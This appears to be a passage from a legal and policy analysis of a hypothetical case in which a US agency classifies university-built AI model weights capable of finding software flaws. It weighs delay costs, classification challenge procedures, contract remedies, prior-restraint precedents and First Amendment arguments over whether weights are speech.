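If the weights go to an approved laboratory, sponsorship takes a month, and restarting the work takes six weeks after the clearances arrive, the project would stop for about nine months at Secret level and ten or eleven at Top Secret. Nine months is half the time left on the award. The universities have been spending about $1.67 million a month. If they keep spending at half that rate during a nine-month stop, the delay would cost $7.5 million, a quarter of the money left.

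| | Weights never released | Weights public for one week |
|---|---|---|
| Copies to find | 120 files, plus backups | The same, plus an unknown number of downloads |
| Delay at Secret level | About nine months | About nine months |
| Staff remaining | 60 of 120, or 40 if one university refuses | The same, or fewer |
| Effect on an attacker | Denies access, if nothing has leaked | Almost none |

A week of public access changes the benefits of classifying a model far more than the drawbacks. If 2,000 people downloaded the model that week and the agency somehow recovered 99% of the copies, 20 would remain, and anyone holding one could share it with everybody else. The foreign researchers who had lost their jobs could download the model at home and continue the work without their former colleagues. The agency would have halved its own team and given the departed researchers a nine-month lead.

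The estimates of staff losses are guesses, and a team with many people who already hold clearances from other projects would lose far fewer. The delay is harder to reduce because most of it is time spent waiting for clearances.

### Leaving this model open

The agency could instead let the universities publish the present model and classify only its successor, under a separate contract. It would decide on classification before awarding the contract, as the directive recommends, and universities that do not want classified work could decline. Sponsorship for a facility clearance can begin while the agency is still inviting bids, so the wait for clearance need not interrupt any research. The contract could also give the government clear control of the weights.

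This option lets the present model become public. It therefore makes sense if the model adds little to what attackers can already download, or if the dangerous ability is likely to be much stronger in the next version. It is a poor choice if the present model can already break into systems that nobody can repair quickly.

Buying a classified copy gives American officials a better tool but doesn't keep the original from anyone else, so an official who fears misuse of the public model shouldn't accept the purchase as a substitute. The agency would take the weights, train them further on secret data and keep the result on its own machines, while the original stayed public. This is cheap and fast. The government probably has the right to use the weights already, so it would mostly be paying for the universities' help or for a contractor to adapt the model.

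The June 2026 order on advanced AI could make a voluntary delay more useful. AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026) summarises the order as setting up a clearinghouse for AI and cybersecurity. The universities could report the flaws the model finds to the clearinghouse. For the model in the example, a voluntary delay looks better than classification unless further tests show that the model can exploit flaws faster than defenders can fix them.

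### Who can challenge the classification

The classification order has its own procedure for objections, but most of the people affected can't use it. Only an "authorized holder", meaning someone who meets the conditions for access to the information, may bring a formal challenge. In the example, none of the 120 staff qualifies on the day of the decision. The universities need an ally with a clearance and a recognised need to see the weights, perhaps a scientist at a national laboratory. This person doesn't have to work for the agency that classified the weights.

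A challenge must be in writing, but it need only question why the information is classified, according to the Information Security Oversight Office's *Classification Challenges*. The agency must have an impartial official or panel review the challenge, and it must not retaliate against the challenger. It has 60 days to reply or to give a date when it will. If it hasn't replied after 120 days, the challenger can take the challenge to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel.

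Otherwise the challenger must finish any appeal within the agency, which has 90 days to answer. The challenger then has 60 days to appeal to the panel. A majority of the panel members present can overturn the classification, according to the National Archives' *Classification Challenges*. The agency then has 60 days to ask the president to overrule the panel. The panel has no power over Restricted Data. The weights stay classified throughout the process.

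An agency that used its full 60 and 90 days would keep the case from the panel for five months. If the challenger first had to wait 197 days for a Secret clearance, the total delay would be nearly a year. By then, someone else may well have released an equally capable model.

Universities that sue first can also lose access to this procedure, since an agency doesn't have to process a challenge to information that is the subject of pending litigation. A researcher who gets a clearance in order to challenge has to sign a nondisclosure agreement, which is enforceable and may weaken a later free-speech claim. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld the government's claim to the profits of a former CIA officer who had published a book without the review he had agreed to.

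People without clearances can contest a classification in two ways. They can ask about it informally. The oversight office encourages holders of information to do this, and nothing stops a university from doing it too. A letter pointing out that the government never controlled the weights might be enough to make the agency's lawyers reconsider. Anyone may also request a mandatory declassification review, but the agency must be able to find the file and can take about a year to answer.

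### Claiming money and refusing new terms

If the project is a procurement contract and the agency cancels it for convenience, the university can normally recover its costs and a reasonable profit on the work done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. The university submits a claim to the contracting officer and can appeal to a board of contract appeals or to the Court of Federal Claims.

Cooperative agreements are a harder case because lawyers disagree about when they count as contracts for this purpose. In two emergency rulings in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that challenges to cancelled research and education grants mostly belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which hears claims for money. A university might therefore have to sue for its costs in one court and for its right to publish in another.

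Refusing an amendment is the easiest way to resist, and MIT got its wording changed that way in 1981. The three universities in the example would risk up to $30 million, the unspent half of the award. Refusing keeps the existing terms in place but doesn't settle whether the weights are secret. If the universities refuse together, they also keep the people the agency needs, which is probably their best leverage.

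### Prior restraint and the *Progressive* case

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech before it happens. American courts presume that such orders are unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher take their test from the opinion of one justice, who asked whether publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. They also point out that classifying the history had not by itself stopped the newspapers, so the government had to ask for a court order.

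In 1979 the government won a court order stopping *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, from publishing an article titled "The H-Bomb Secret". The federal judge reasoned that free speech could not extend to information destructive enough to end free speech altogether. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper published a letter containing similar information. No higher court ruled on the order, and it does not bind other judges.

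The case helps an agency less than its outcome suggests. The judge could rely on the Atomic Energy Act, which expressly allows injunctions, but no comparable statute supports the classification order. The harm from a hydrogen bomb was also beyond dispute, whereas a single test has shown that the model in the example can find flaws. Mark and Scher doubt that speculative risks from AI would meet the standard without hard evidence. Only one writer did the magazine's research, and secrecy still lasted only about six months.

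### What *Bernstein* decided

Daniel Bernstein's case is closer to the universities' situation because it involved academic software. As a doctoral student at Berkeley in the 1990s, Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused to let him share either the source code (the version people write and read) or a paper describing it. Bernstein sued and won in the district court.

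In 1999 a panel of the appeals court also ruled for Bernstein, but more narrowly. It held that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. It declined to extend that holding to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. The full court then withdrew the opinion so it could rehear the case, but the dispute ended before the court ruled, and Bernstein was free to post the program.

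*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) reads the case as holding that something can be speech even though it is code, a more modest claim than the common summary, "code is speech". Later courts used the case's reasoning but did not always protect the software. In 2001, one court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld a ban on distributing it because the ban targeted what the program did.

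### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein thinks weights fall outside what *Bernstein* protects as speech. A programmer can read source code and learn how it works, but even an expert can't read billions of weights, and people mostly use them to make a computer do something. Rozenshtein borrows an example from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that the best way to explain a new padlock may be to hand one over. If that made the padlock speech, almost everything would be speech. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) also treats sharing weights as conduct. Mark and Scher agree about weights but think the algorithms people write to train them are probably protected.

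Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, argues that this treats data as if it were a program. On this account, a language model's weights are a record of the speech it was trained on, and separate algorithms act on them. The people who choose the training text exercise editorial judgment, which the Supreme Court protected in a 2024 case about social media. Weights can be speech even though nobody can read them, just as the music on a compact disc is speech even though nobody can read the disc's pits. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts, so the makers' choices affect a model's output.

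The compact disc comparison is imperfect because a disc plays back a song that somebody recorded, while a model produces text that nobody wrote. Paradis concedes that weights are much further from the original than ordinary compressed files are, but doubts that this matters under existing law. Rozenshtein's argument is also weaker for weights that come from open science, because researchers use checkpoints as data and Rozenshtein accepts that the law may protect scientific data. The counterargument is that most people who download a finished model want to run it.

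Classification also restricts more than a ban on downloads does. Rozenshtein allows that a restriction might violate users' rights if it stopped them from using a model at all, but notes that most people use models online and don't need the weights. If the agency classified every copy in the example, no uncleared person could use the model online either. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) defends a right to receive what AI systems write, and the universities could make that argument on their users' behalf. Salib, a law professor, denies that AI output is protected speech but accepts that laws burdening tools for speech deserve some scrutiny.

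If a court treated the weights as speech, the universities could still lose. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The Supreme Court has accepted national security as such an interest, as in 2010, when it upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution. If the court decided that the government was concerned only with what the model does, it would probably apply a test that is easier for the government to meet. The agency's best evidence that this was its only concern would be a decision to classify only the flaw-finding checkpoints and leave the paper and the training code alone.

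In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unsettled whether weights are speech, but would still build free-speech safeguards into any licensing system for them. In older licensing cases, courts required clear standards, quick decisions and judicial review, and made the government justify a refusal. The classification order gives an uncleared university few of these protections, so the universities have a procedural argument even if they can't prove that the weights are speech.

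A state university may not be able to claim free-speech rights against the federal government, so individual researchers should join any suit contesting the classification. The best claim would start with the researchers' paper and source code, which courts are most likely to protect, and add the weights as scientific data that other researchers need to check the results.
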